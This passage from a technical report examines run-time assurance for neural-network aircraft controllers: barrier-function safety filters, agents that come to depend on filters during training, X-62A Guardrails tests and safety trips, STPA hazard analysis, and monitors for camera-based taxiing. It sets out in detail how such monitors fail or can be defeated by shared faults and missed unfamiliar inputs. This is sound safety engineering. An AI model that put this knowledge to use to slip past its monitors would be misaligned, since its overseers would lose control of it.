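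Delay also moves the edge. If one second passes between the measurement and the braking, the wingman covers another 40 metres, so the edge moves from 310 to 350 metres. The designer can subtract $v\tau$ from $h$, where $\tau$ is the longest delay, but must subtract more if the wingman could speed up during the delay.

The last problem is that several constraints can each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. At 330 metres the wingman must slow at 3.75 m/s² or more. If a second barrier, protecting against a stall, limits deceleration to 2 m/s², no command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. Proving each barrier separately would not reveal this conflict. The designers have to show that every state in the combined safe set has at least one command that satisfies all the constraints. In this example, that would mean making the wingman slow down earlier.

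Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the program has no solution, and also suggest one for when a gust or other unmodelled effect has pushed the aircraft outside the safe set. A practical filter may therefore contain a simplex system to handle its own failures, and engineers have to verify both the filter and the simplex system.

### Training with a filter

A network that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid the dangers the filter removes, so it could fly well in tests and badly whenever the filter failed. Hamilton and colleagues mainly studied this risk in their docking experiments. They trained 880 agents, ten from different random starting points in each of 88 arrangements. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two or three dimensions, and the training algorithms were PPO and SAC, both common in reinforcement learning. They then tested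 each finished agent 100 times, with and without the filter.

These are the results for PPO agents docking in two dimensions with an explicit filter, one whose safe set the designers calculated in advance:

| How the agents trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps breaking a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 44% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 68% | 69% | 0.2% |
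| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Filter, penalty when it intervened | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Filter, learning from the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The agents that trained behind the filter without a penalty came to depend heavily on it. They had the highest success rate of all with the filter on and one of the lowest with it off. Agents that were penalized for each intervention seem to have avoided most of this dependence in docking, but they still relied on the filter for safety, breaking a speed limit in 39% of their steps once it was off.

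Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, partly because of the random starting point. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with the filter and a penalty docked in 89% of attempts whether the filter was on or off. With it off, they broke a limit in about 1% of steps. Training with an explicit switching system and a penalty also worked well in both versions of the task, probably because switching intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more and sees more of the consequences of its own choices.

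The comparison between algorithms is less informative because SAC agents rarely docked under any arrangement and the task's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

The most reliable method overall was to train the network without protection and penalise it for breaking limits. That would be reckless on a real aircraft but is possible in a simulator, where AI pilots do most of their learning. A programme could train the network this way, measure how often it breaks limits with the filter off to see how much it would rely on protection, and then fly it with the filter on.

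*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a more favourable view of training with protection. Its networks controlled a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a quadrotor. They also set the wait before each next command, with longer waits reducing communication. Removing the run-time protection and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on the quadrotor, and made control noticeably worse on the cart and the quadrotor. Because the experiment removed the protection and the penalty together, it cannot separate their effects. The paper attributes the results partly to the trained network being able to use the protection in operation, which helps while the protection works but is also a form of dependence.

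### Flight tests on the X-62

A related filter has flown on a full-size fighter. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report five flights of the X-62 in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails does not solve a quadratic program, because the calculations for an implicit filter grow too quickly with the complexity of the aircraft model. It blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead:

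$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The computer predicts the path of this turn from the present state, and $h$ is the smallest safety margin along it. Far from any limit, the backup's weight $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe region, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the pilot commands 0.4 g while the backup commands 1.6 g, the aircraft receives a command of 1.0 g. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the edge the blending begins. Blending takes less computation than an optimisation, but it does not find the smallest safe change, and near a limit it can alter a command that was already safe.

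The pilot tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios. In one, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above and then below that range. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the aircraft into a geofence while Guardrails held it parallel to the boundary. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g, and one of these lasted ten minutes.

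Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and outside the restricted airspace, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced that limit by clipping the command, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as simply as the model assumed, but the real controls overshot. A margin below the true limit or a better model of the controls would prevent this.

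The tests also exposed problems with the blending. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also became active further from the floor than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. No limit covered this, and the model did not predict changes in airspeed.

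No neural network flew the aircraft in these tests. An earlier Air Force Research Laboratory study, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), analysed the hazards of a proposed flight called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation behind a crewed leader. An optimisation-based filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. Guardrails has shown that a blended filter can work on a real fighter, but it has not shown how the filter would interact with a neural network.

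A pilot trying to break the limits tests the filter hard, but a network could reach states the pilot never tried. The backup turn assumes the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, and an aircraft in a dogfight is often upside down. A filter for air combat would need a backup manoeuvre that works from any attitude the network might reach.

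## Deciding which limits to monitor, and trusting the monitor's inputs

A run-time monitor enforces only the limits that engineers wrote into it, and it tracks the aircraft only through sensors. A switching system or safety filter can work as designed and the aircraft can still crash, because nobody foresaw a danger or because a sensor gave the wrong position. Before flight, engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing limits. To guard against bad inputs, they add independent sensors and detectors that flag data unlike the network's training data.

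### How hazard analysis finds the limits

Older methods of hazard analysis concentrate on parts that break. They can miss accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly, for example when one component sends a speed in feet per second and another reads it as knots. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover these accidents too. It treats the aircraft and the people around it as a network of controllers, and looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. The analysis proceeds in this order:

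1. List the losses that nobody will accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft.
2. List the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what information comes back.
4. Identify unsafe control actions. For each signal in the diagram, analysts consider the effect of sending it in the wrong situation, not sending it when needed, sending it too early or too late, and sustaining it for too long or too short a time.
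5. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.
6. Write requirements that would prevent the scenarios or limit the harm.

Some of these requirements become limits for the monitor. Others apply to the sensors, the crew's procedures or the network's training.

### The Have Leash analysis

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to Have Leash, the proposed test of a neural-network wingman flying with a crewed leader. This was the first such analysis of a neural network under run-time assurance. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

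Besides the collision and boundary filter, a separate envelope monitor would give control to the pilot if a variable such as airspeed or angle of attack went outside its limits. The pilot could also take over at any time.

| Finding | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 5 | The aircraft is damaged or destroyed |
| Hazards | 6 | The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace |
| Soft safety constraints | 4 | Stay out of the leader's jet wash |
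| Common-cause scenarios | 14 | GPS drops out |
| Numbered requirements | 86 | The filter finishes its calculation within its time slot |

Only five of the 86 requirements concern the network's output. Sixteen concern the filter's output, and 42 concern what the leader sends to the wingman, partly because the analysis repeats similar rules for each item in the leader's report, such as remaining fuel. Hobbs and colleagues describe the detailed tables as work in progress. The tables cover seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman and one of the nine links between the aircraft and the ground, so a finished analysis would probably have more requirements.

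These four unsafe control actions show the range of the findings:

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a manoeuvre that would break the separation limit or cross the boundary | Its training did not take the safety constraints into account | Penalise such commands in training, or train with run-time assurance |
| The filter sends a command that makes the wingman lose control | The filter's chosen path runs through the leader's jet wash | The safety pilot watches for this, because the filter has no knowledge of jet wash |
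| The filter sends no command when the wingman needs one to keep its separation or stay inside the boundary | The crew switches the filter off, then on again when the wingman is already in violation | The controls check for a violation and warn the crew before they switch the filter back on |
| The leader sends an inaccurate position report | A sensor fails or the data become corrupted | The aircraft check whether the report is plausible, and the wingman follows a contingency plan if it is not |

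The filter causes the second and third of these. If it is switched on when the aircraft is already outside the safe set, it may be unable to find a safe command. A test of the filter alone could easily miss this, because the fault begins when a crew member uses a switch. The analysis also showed that the design needed six more signals, including one that alerts the crew to network faults.

STPA can't prove that a list of hazards is complete. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed stakeholders and drew on three earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, but another team might have found other hazards. They also left out much of what an operational wingman would face by assuming daylight, good visibility, no enemy and an altitude range that ruled out hitting the ground.

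### Dangers without a clean limit

Some of the dangers in Have Leash are easy to describe but hard to turn into enforceable limits. The study defines the jet wash as a zone within 50 feet of the leader's path over the previous 60 seconds. A wingman that crosses this zone quickly may be unharmed, while one that stays in it could lose control. A filter that blocked all entry to the zone would prevent many harmless crossings.

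Hobbs and colleagues therefore made it a soft constraint. The network learns to respect it in training, but the filter does not enforce it. The other soft constraints keep the wingman's nose behind the leader's tail, keep the wingman from flying above the leader, and limit the closing speed at short range. In the test, the safety pilot would decide when a violation had become dangerous. An uncrewed aircraft would instead need a written rule, perhaps a maximum time in the jet wash, and a better model of where the wash goes.

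Other dangers depend on how a person reacts. In one of the common-cause scenarios, the wingman makes a manoeuvre the leader does not expect, and in another it forces the leader to change course. The wingman could do either without breaking the separation limit. Engineers could reduce the risk by limiting its closing speed, but whether a manoeuvre surprises the leader also depends on the briefing and on what the leader is doing at the time.

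A tactically foolish manoeuvre is harder still to monitor for. Suppose an aircraft flown by a network has an enemy behind it and makes a long, hard turn, losing so much speed that it can no longer escape. Its altitude, load and airspeed may stay within their limits throughout. Whether the turn was foolish depends on the enemy's position, speed and weapons, and on the other manoeuvres available. A monitor that could assess this would have to solve much of the air combat problem itself, and would probably be about as hard to verify as the network.

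This is an example of a more general difficulty. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a Collins Aerospace presentation (Cofer, 2020), questions whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

An airworthiness authority can leave part of this problem to others, since being shot down is a combat loss rather than a flight safety mishap. The service still has to evaluate the network's tactics, but for military effectiveness. If the foolish turn takes the aircraft towards a friendly one, flight safety is at stake again, but a separation limit can help.

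### When the position is wrong

In the earlier example of a 30-degree dive, the aircraft needs 237 metres to recover. If its height reading is 200 metres too high, the monitor will start the pull-up only 37 metres above the ground. An 80-metre margin would raise this to 117 metres, and the aircraft would still crash. A margin only covers errors up to the size its designers allowed for, and a fault can produce a larger one.

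Simplex can tolerate any error in the network's commands but not in the measured state, which the monitor uses both to predict the aircraft's path and to decide whether that path is safe. If the measured height is too high, neither the monitor nor a network using the same measurement would have data showing that the aircraft needs to pull up.

The plausibility checks proposed for Have Leash would catch a position that jumps a kilometre in one second, but they could miss a slow drift. An error that grows by 1 m/s looks much like ordinary motion, and it reaches 60 metres in a minute.

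In Have Leash, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. The main protection against a wrong report is the safety pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view outside. An uncrewed aircraft needs other equipment to check the reports.

### A network that steers by camera

Engineers tried this on the ground in Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Boeing supplied an experimental taxiing system called TaxiNet. Its neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version of the network with about 100 layers and more than two million trained parameters.

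Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, measured how TaxiNet performed without monitors. They ran more than 4,000 simulated tests of 30 seconds each, with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They then retrained the network on more varied images and repeated the tests:

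| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The tests were harsher than normal taxiing, because the aircraft could start 8 metres from the centreline, pointing 30 degrees away from it. Even so, the best network in the table left the runway about once in 170 runs.

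The original network did badly in dim morning light, at an intersection where the runway's markings disappeared, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. Fremont and colleagues confirmed the shadow's effect by turning shadows off in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, every failed run they repeated met the requirement, so the fault was in the network's perception, not the steering. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the network in the last row still handled the intersection badly.

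### Independent monitors for the runway

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace surrounded the network with conventional monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline in different ways:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is normally the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has a larger estimated error, and can also correct the GPS monitor's position.
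- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. It takes over if neither of the others is available.

A selector continually chooses the source with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses that source to predict where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft does not have to stop on the runway for every brief error. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

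To test the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at 4 p.m., while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer describes individual runs and gives no failure rate to compare with those of Fremont and colleagues, so the tests show that the arrangement can work but not how often it would fail.

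The programme also tested its methods on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the system detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera or added noise to its images.

A simpler kind of monitor checks the network's output without a second position source. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, applies such checks to a similar taxiing network. One raised an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasted for about ten seconds. Brief errors did not matter because the steering controller would correct them. These checks can catch erratic output, but not a steady output of zero error while the aircraft drifts towards the grass.

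He and colleagues also used simulation to choose alarm thresholds. When they set the permitted distance from the centreline at 30 feet, almost every run exceeded it. At 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet none did. A wider threshold reduces alarms but lets the aircraft get closer to the runway's edge.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The Collins system also had a monitor that checked whether each camera image resembled the training data. A common detector of this kind is an autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a strangeness score $s$.

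Conformal anomaly detection turns this score into an alarm with a known false alarm rate. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes detectors of this type evaluated on airport images, among other data. The designer first scores $n$ familiar images that the detector did not train on. For a new image, the computer calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of familiar images with a score of at least } s}{n + 1}$$

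If four of 999 familiar images score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.5%. A detector that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is 1% or less will flag at most about 1% of familiar images. At ten images a second, that could mean six false alarms a minute. Designers can reduce the number by combining evidence from several images, although consecutive images are so alike that false alarms tend to come in runs.

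The method does not limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses, and researchers can measure misses only on the unfamiliar images they thought to collect. In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant tested a detector called ODIN on networks that classify small photographs. In one test, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, an earlier detector missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones and ODIN missed 4.3%. Those unfamiliar images came from a different collection than the familiar ones, so they might have been easier to detect than an unexpected shadow on a familiar runway.

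When unfamiliar images are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 1% of the familiar ones. Out of a million images, it would catch 95 unfamiliar ones, miss five and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

The Collins system sensibly uses such an unreliable signal. Its detector helps determine when the network may resume after the aircraft has slowed or stopped, so a false alarm only prolongs the delay. If the detector misses an unfamiliar image and the network resumes too early, the position monitors are still working.

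An unfamiliar input also does not necessarily produce a wrong output. Fremont and colleagues added a tyre mark to the simulated runway and found that it made almost no difference to TaxiNet. Conversely, a network can fail on an image that closely resembles its training data. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, call such inputs "surprises" and consider monitors for them difficult to specify and build. They also point out that many detectors are themselves built with machine learning, which brings back the certification problem the monitor was supposed to avoid.

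Asaadi and colleagues use a detector's output to estimate the aircraft's risk. Their model calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, using the images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier positions. When the detector flags an image, the model stops treating that image as good evidence of position.

The model divides the aircraft's possible positions into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the limit of 2 metres from the centreline. When the input data is completely unfamiliar, the model spreads probability evenly over the possible positions. If each interval gets equal weight, the model's output is a 78% probability that the aircraft is within that limit, even though the model has no useful information. An alarm threshold would have to be well above 78%.

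More recent work tries to make the safety system act on the uncertainty directly. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network produces a set of possible positions instead of a single estimate, and the set contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. A shield then permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set, so greater uncertainty leads to more cautious steering. If a taxiing aircraft might be on the centreline or 3 metres left of it, the shield would block a left turn that was safe only from the centreline.

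That probability holds only if the images in service resemble those used to calibrate the method, so the aircraft still needs a way to recognise unfamiliar conditions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) has the same limitation. It calculates the risk for the whole system by combining the probabilities of TaxiNet's errors with a simple model of the aircraft's motion. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring such assumptions in operation, so that the system can detect when a guarantee from the design stage may no longer apply.

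An air combat network may take a dozen measurements as input instead of an image, which makes it easier to check for unfamiliar inputs. A computer can compare each measurement with its range in training. But a high angle of attack, a low speed and a steep bank might each be within its training range even if the three never occurred together in training.

### Faults that reach both the monitor and the network

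A second sensor helps much less if the same fault can affect both. Suppose that each of two position sources has a chance $p$ of an undetected failure during a flight, and that a fraction $\beta$ of those failures hits both at once. The chance of losing both is roughly

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the chance is one in 100 million. If only 1% of the failures are shared, the chance is about one in a million, a hundred times higher.

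The runway monitors use different methods, but they are not fully independent. Fog could cause both the neural network and the vision monitor to fail. If the vision monitor locked on to the wrong line at an intersection, it could reset the GPS monitor to a wrong position, and the inertial monitor could then start from the same error. In combat, an enemy can jam GPS or imitate its signals for every aircraft in the area. Jamming is usually easier to handle because the signal disappears, whereas a false signal may look normal.

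One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor for conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light. According to Fenn and colleagues, Jha and colleagues objected in 2020 that the main system will nearly always have better sensors and processing than its monitor, and proposed that the monitor use the main system's inputs. This gives the monitor better information but makes it more vulnerable to shared faults.

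Software that prepares the data can also create a shared fault. If the same program cleans up the sensor data for both the network and the monitor, an error in it corrupts the input to both. Fenn and colleagues point out that this program then needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. Designers can avoid this by giving the monitor the raw data, although the monitor may then be out of sync with the network.

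Shared computers and clocks raise similar problems. Have Leash requires the network, the filter and the other components to stay synchronized, and suggests that they share a clock. This prevents late or mismatched commands, but a fault in that clock could disrupt every component. The study also suggests running the filter's calculation twice. Two copies of the same program would protect against a hardware fault but would repeat any design mistake.

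Fenn and colleagues describe what current civil practice would require if the monitor had to meet level A. The learned function would have to reach at least level C, the monitor would have to detect all of the learned function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function could be allowed to disable the monitor. They think engineers could meet the third requirement by isolating the monitor from the learned function, but they are unsure whether a learned function can satisfy the first two.

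## The X-62A: layered protection for AI in a real fighter

In December 2022, machine-learning agents (learned controllers that act as pilots) first flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A. Nobody had verified the agents to the standard normally required of safety-critical software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, explains that high risk and a lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of flight. The X-62A's designers had given it independent control, so it could take over from an unreliable controller and hand the aircraft to a pilot on board.

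### An aircraft that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like a different aircraft. It has flown since the 1990s, mostly as the NF-16D VISTA, which the US Air Force renamed in June 2021. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it to give students practice with dangerously bad handling. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says in Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* that almost a thousand students and staff have flown it for this and other test work. Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, counted 334 flights from 1999 to 2001 under a single contract. The aircraft already had protection against controllers that might fly badly, and for safety purposes a neural network is another such controller.

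| Part | Job | Changed for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Original F-16 flight control computer | Flies the aircraft when the experimental system is off | No |
| VISTA Simulation System | Makes the aircraft respond like the one it is imitating | Replaced by 2022 |
| System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) | Lets software command the simulation in place of a pilot | Added |
| ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM) | Hosts the agents | Added |
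| Safety trips | Disengage the experimental system near a limit | No |
| Safety pilots | Supervise, disengage the agent and take over | No |

The X-62A's upgrade left its protective systems unchanged. Calspan (2022), the company that supports the aircraft's operations, says the new simulation system works alongside the original flight control computer instead of replacing it, and that testing relies on the aircraft's unmodified safety systems. According to an older Calspan data sheet, *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), this arrangement lets engineers change the simulation system quickly without extensive verification, because that system is not critical to the safety of flight.

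Lockheed Martin supplies SACS, through which the agents send commands to the real aircraft as if it were a simulated one. Que Harris, the company's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, calls SACS a "sandbox for autonomy" in a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

ADOM comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and is partly named after Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the dogfights. It connects agents from several organisations to the aircraft. According to APL, it also contains simulated weapons, the training rules and safety protocols, and communication links that let the pilots and the ground team follow what is happening. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, says the agents can't fly the X-62A without it. APL also supplied agents, so it was partly checking its own work against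 the training rules. The aircraft's safety trips are older than ADOM and do not come from APL.

The pilot in command sits in the rear cockpit, which has all the controls and displays needed for that role. The person in the front seat, who flies the simulation, need not be qualified on the aircraft. The Test Pilot School's instructors train specifically to become safety pilots.

### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

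SACS sends the agent data about the aircraft's state, and the agent replies with a command. The exact commands used in the dogfights are not public, but the safety filter that Singletary and colleagues later flew on the X-62A used the same interface. Their software sent two numbers, a load factor (how many g to pull) and a roll rate.

Suppose that an agent flying straight and level at 200 m/s asks for 4 g. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate. In the simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use, the pitch angle $\theta$ changes at

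$$\dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}\,(N_z\cos\phi - \cos\theta) = \frac{9.81}{200}\,(4 - 1) \approx 0.147 \text{ rad/s}$$

where $N_z$ is the load factor, $V$ the speed and $\phi$ the bank angle. This is about 8.4 degrees per second. Lower layers of the control system then work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder to produce that rate. A roll-rate command goes to those layers directly, with no conversion.

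The aircraft takes time to respond. The model treats this as a simple lag:

$$\dot N_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau}$$

Here $u_z$ is the requested load factor and $\tau$ is a time constant. If $\tau$ were half a second, the aircraft would reach 2.9 g after half a second and 3.6 g after one second.

An agent using this path never moves a control surface directly. Any output, however strange, is only a request for a pitch or roll rate, which conventional software has to carry out. The common interface also makes agents easy to exchange. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched from one programme's algorithms to another's in minutes.

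### A safety trip

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits and that the system was proven in the late 1990s. The full list of limits is not public, but it presumably includes load, airspeed and angle of attack. The trips appear to run on hardware called the VISTA Integrity Monitor, which Calspan's data sheet describes as quadruply redundant, so a single fault should not disable it.

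When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trip disengages the experimental control system, so the agent's commands stop reaching the control surfaces. The aircraft stabilises itself, and the safety pilot takes control. This is a simplex architecture, except that a person takes over at the end.

Like any simplex trigger, the trip needs a margin for delay. In the same model, suppose the trip is set at 7 g and an agent commands 9 g. The load is rising at 4 g per second as it passes 7 g. If disengaging takes a tenth of a second, the load overshoots the trip setting by almost 0.4 g, so the setting has to be at least that far below what the airframe can bear.

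Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that during the recovery "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be getting worse before they slowly improve. He also said the trips protect the aircraft "very, very well", which is why the team left them unchanged when it gave the aircraft to "completely unproven robots".

The X-62A's safety trips are part of the aircraft and work whatever the agent does. The rules that help agents avoid collisions and prevent improper use of weapons are in the agents' training and in the software that hosts them, so they are only as reliable as that newer software. The War Zone also calls code in the agents for these purposes "safety trips", which seems to merge the two kinds of protection.

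### From simulation to a head-on pass

The agents taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in these simulations, which had no rule against overloading the aircraft. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the team added such a rule before live flight.

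*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the build-up that followed. Teams ran their software first against a simulated aircraft, then with real flight hardware in the loop, and finally in flight. DARPA had planned to use subscale aircraft before the X-62A but dropped that stage. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron says this saved a year or more. As a result, the first real aircraft the agents flew was a fighter with people in it, which would have been hard to justify without the trips.

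The first series ran from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests, shared by ACE and the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, while AACO's agents engaged a simulated adversary from beyond visual range. Both had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. He did not specify these differences, which matter because much of the evidence about these agents comes from simulation.

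In September 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. The team started with the agent defending, then let it attack, and finally tried head-on engagements. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024).

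Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the aircraft flew at Mach 2. In a head-on engagement, 1,200 miles per hour is more plausibly the closing speed, with each aircraft flying at roughly 600. At that rate, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds. If an agent had turned into its opponent at that distance, a safety pilot would have had very little time to react. Preventing a collision therefore depended heavily on the order of the tests and on the agent following its separation rules. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the 200 limits concerns the distance to another aircraft.

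### The 21 flights and the 100,000 lines

Sources agree on the number of test flights, 21, but disagree about which flights it covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights began. Strauss (2024), in *Up to Speed*, says the 21 flights started in September 2023 and ended with a dogfight in mid-April 2024. DefenseScoop reports that a Department of Defense update gives 21 as the total from December 2022 to September 2023.

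The Department's version is the most reliable, and the test wing also describes the 21 flights as a total. The count almost certainly includes the dogfights, since the period ends in the month they took place. Strauss seems to have mistaken the announcement date, 17 April 2024, for the date of the event. The Air Force has not published a breakdown of the flights, so it is unclear how many were dogfights and how many of the 12 shared tests from December 2022 are in the total.

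Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of what Kohler calls flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. They could load a new version from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded one after take-off.

Calling the changed software "flight-critical" seems to contradict Calspan's statement that the simulation system is not critical to safety. Both can be true if the changed software controlled where the aircraft went while the trips and the safety pilots kept it safe. But nobody has published a breakdown of the changed lines. APL says it coordinated changes to agents, test points, network constraints, control laws and software on board the aircraft. A change to a control law could affect safety differently from a change to an agent.

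With so many changes, the flight record is also weaker evidence about any particular agent. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen on fewer than about one flight in seven. The results are actually spread over many versions from several developers.

### Trips, disengagements and rule violations

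Reports that the flights were safe refer to three kinds of event, and the Air Force has released figures for only two.

| Event | What happens | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | The aircraft automatically disengages the agent near a limit | Not published |
| Pilot disengagement | A safety pilot switches the agent off | Zero for safety reasons in the dogfights, and reportedly in the earlier flights too |
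| Training-rule violation | The agent breaks a rule for safe or proper combat training | Zero in the 2023 campaign |

Kohler writes that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron told reporters that they never had to take control from the AI during the run-up either. Both statements cover only interventions that were necessary. Pilots also take over for ordinary reasons, such as ending a test, as one did in a 2024 safety filter flight on the same aircraft.

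The claim about training rules, which codify safety and ethical norms for airmen, comes from an official in the DARPA video whom The War Zone could not identify. The Department of Defense says the agents' constraints included flight envelope limits, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A record of zero violations is encouraging, especially in head-on engagements, where a small misjudgement could break the separation rule.

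The counts of zero pilot interventions and zero training-rule violations do not show how often the automatic trips activated. A trip may disengage the agent before the pilot sees any reason to, so a flight with several trips could still count as having no pilot intervention. An agent could also reach a limit on load or angle of attack without breaking any training rule.

The number of trips would be the most useful figure for an airworthiness authority, because the simplex calculation of the loss rate starts from it. The published record is consistent with an agent that never came near a limit and with one that caused a trip on every flight, but the second would be much riskier in an aircraft with weaker protection.

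Officials also withheld the results of the dogfights, on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The results matter less here, because winning or losing a dogfight does not show whether an agent flew safely.

### Why the testers called the flights low risk

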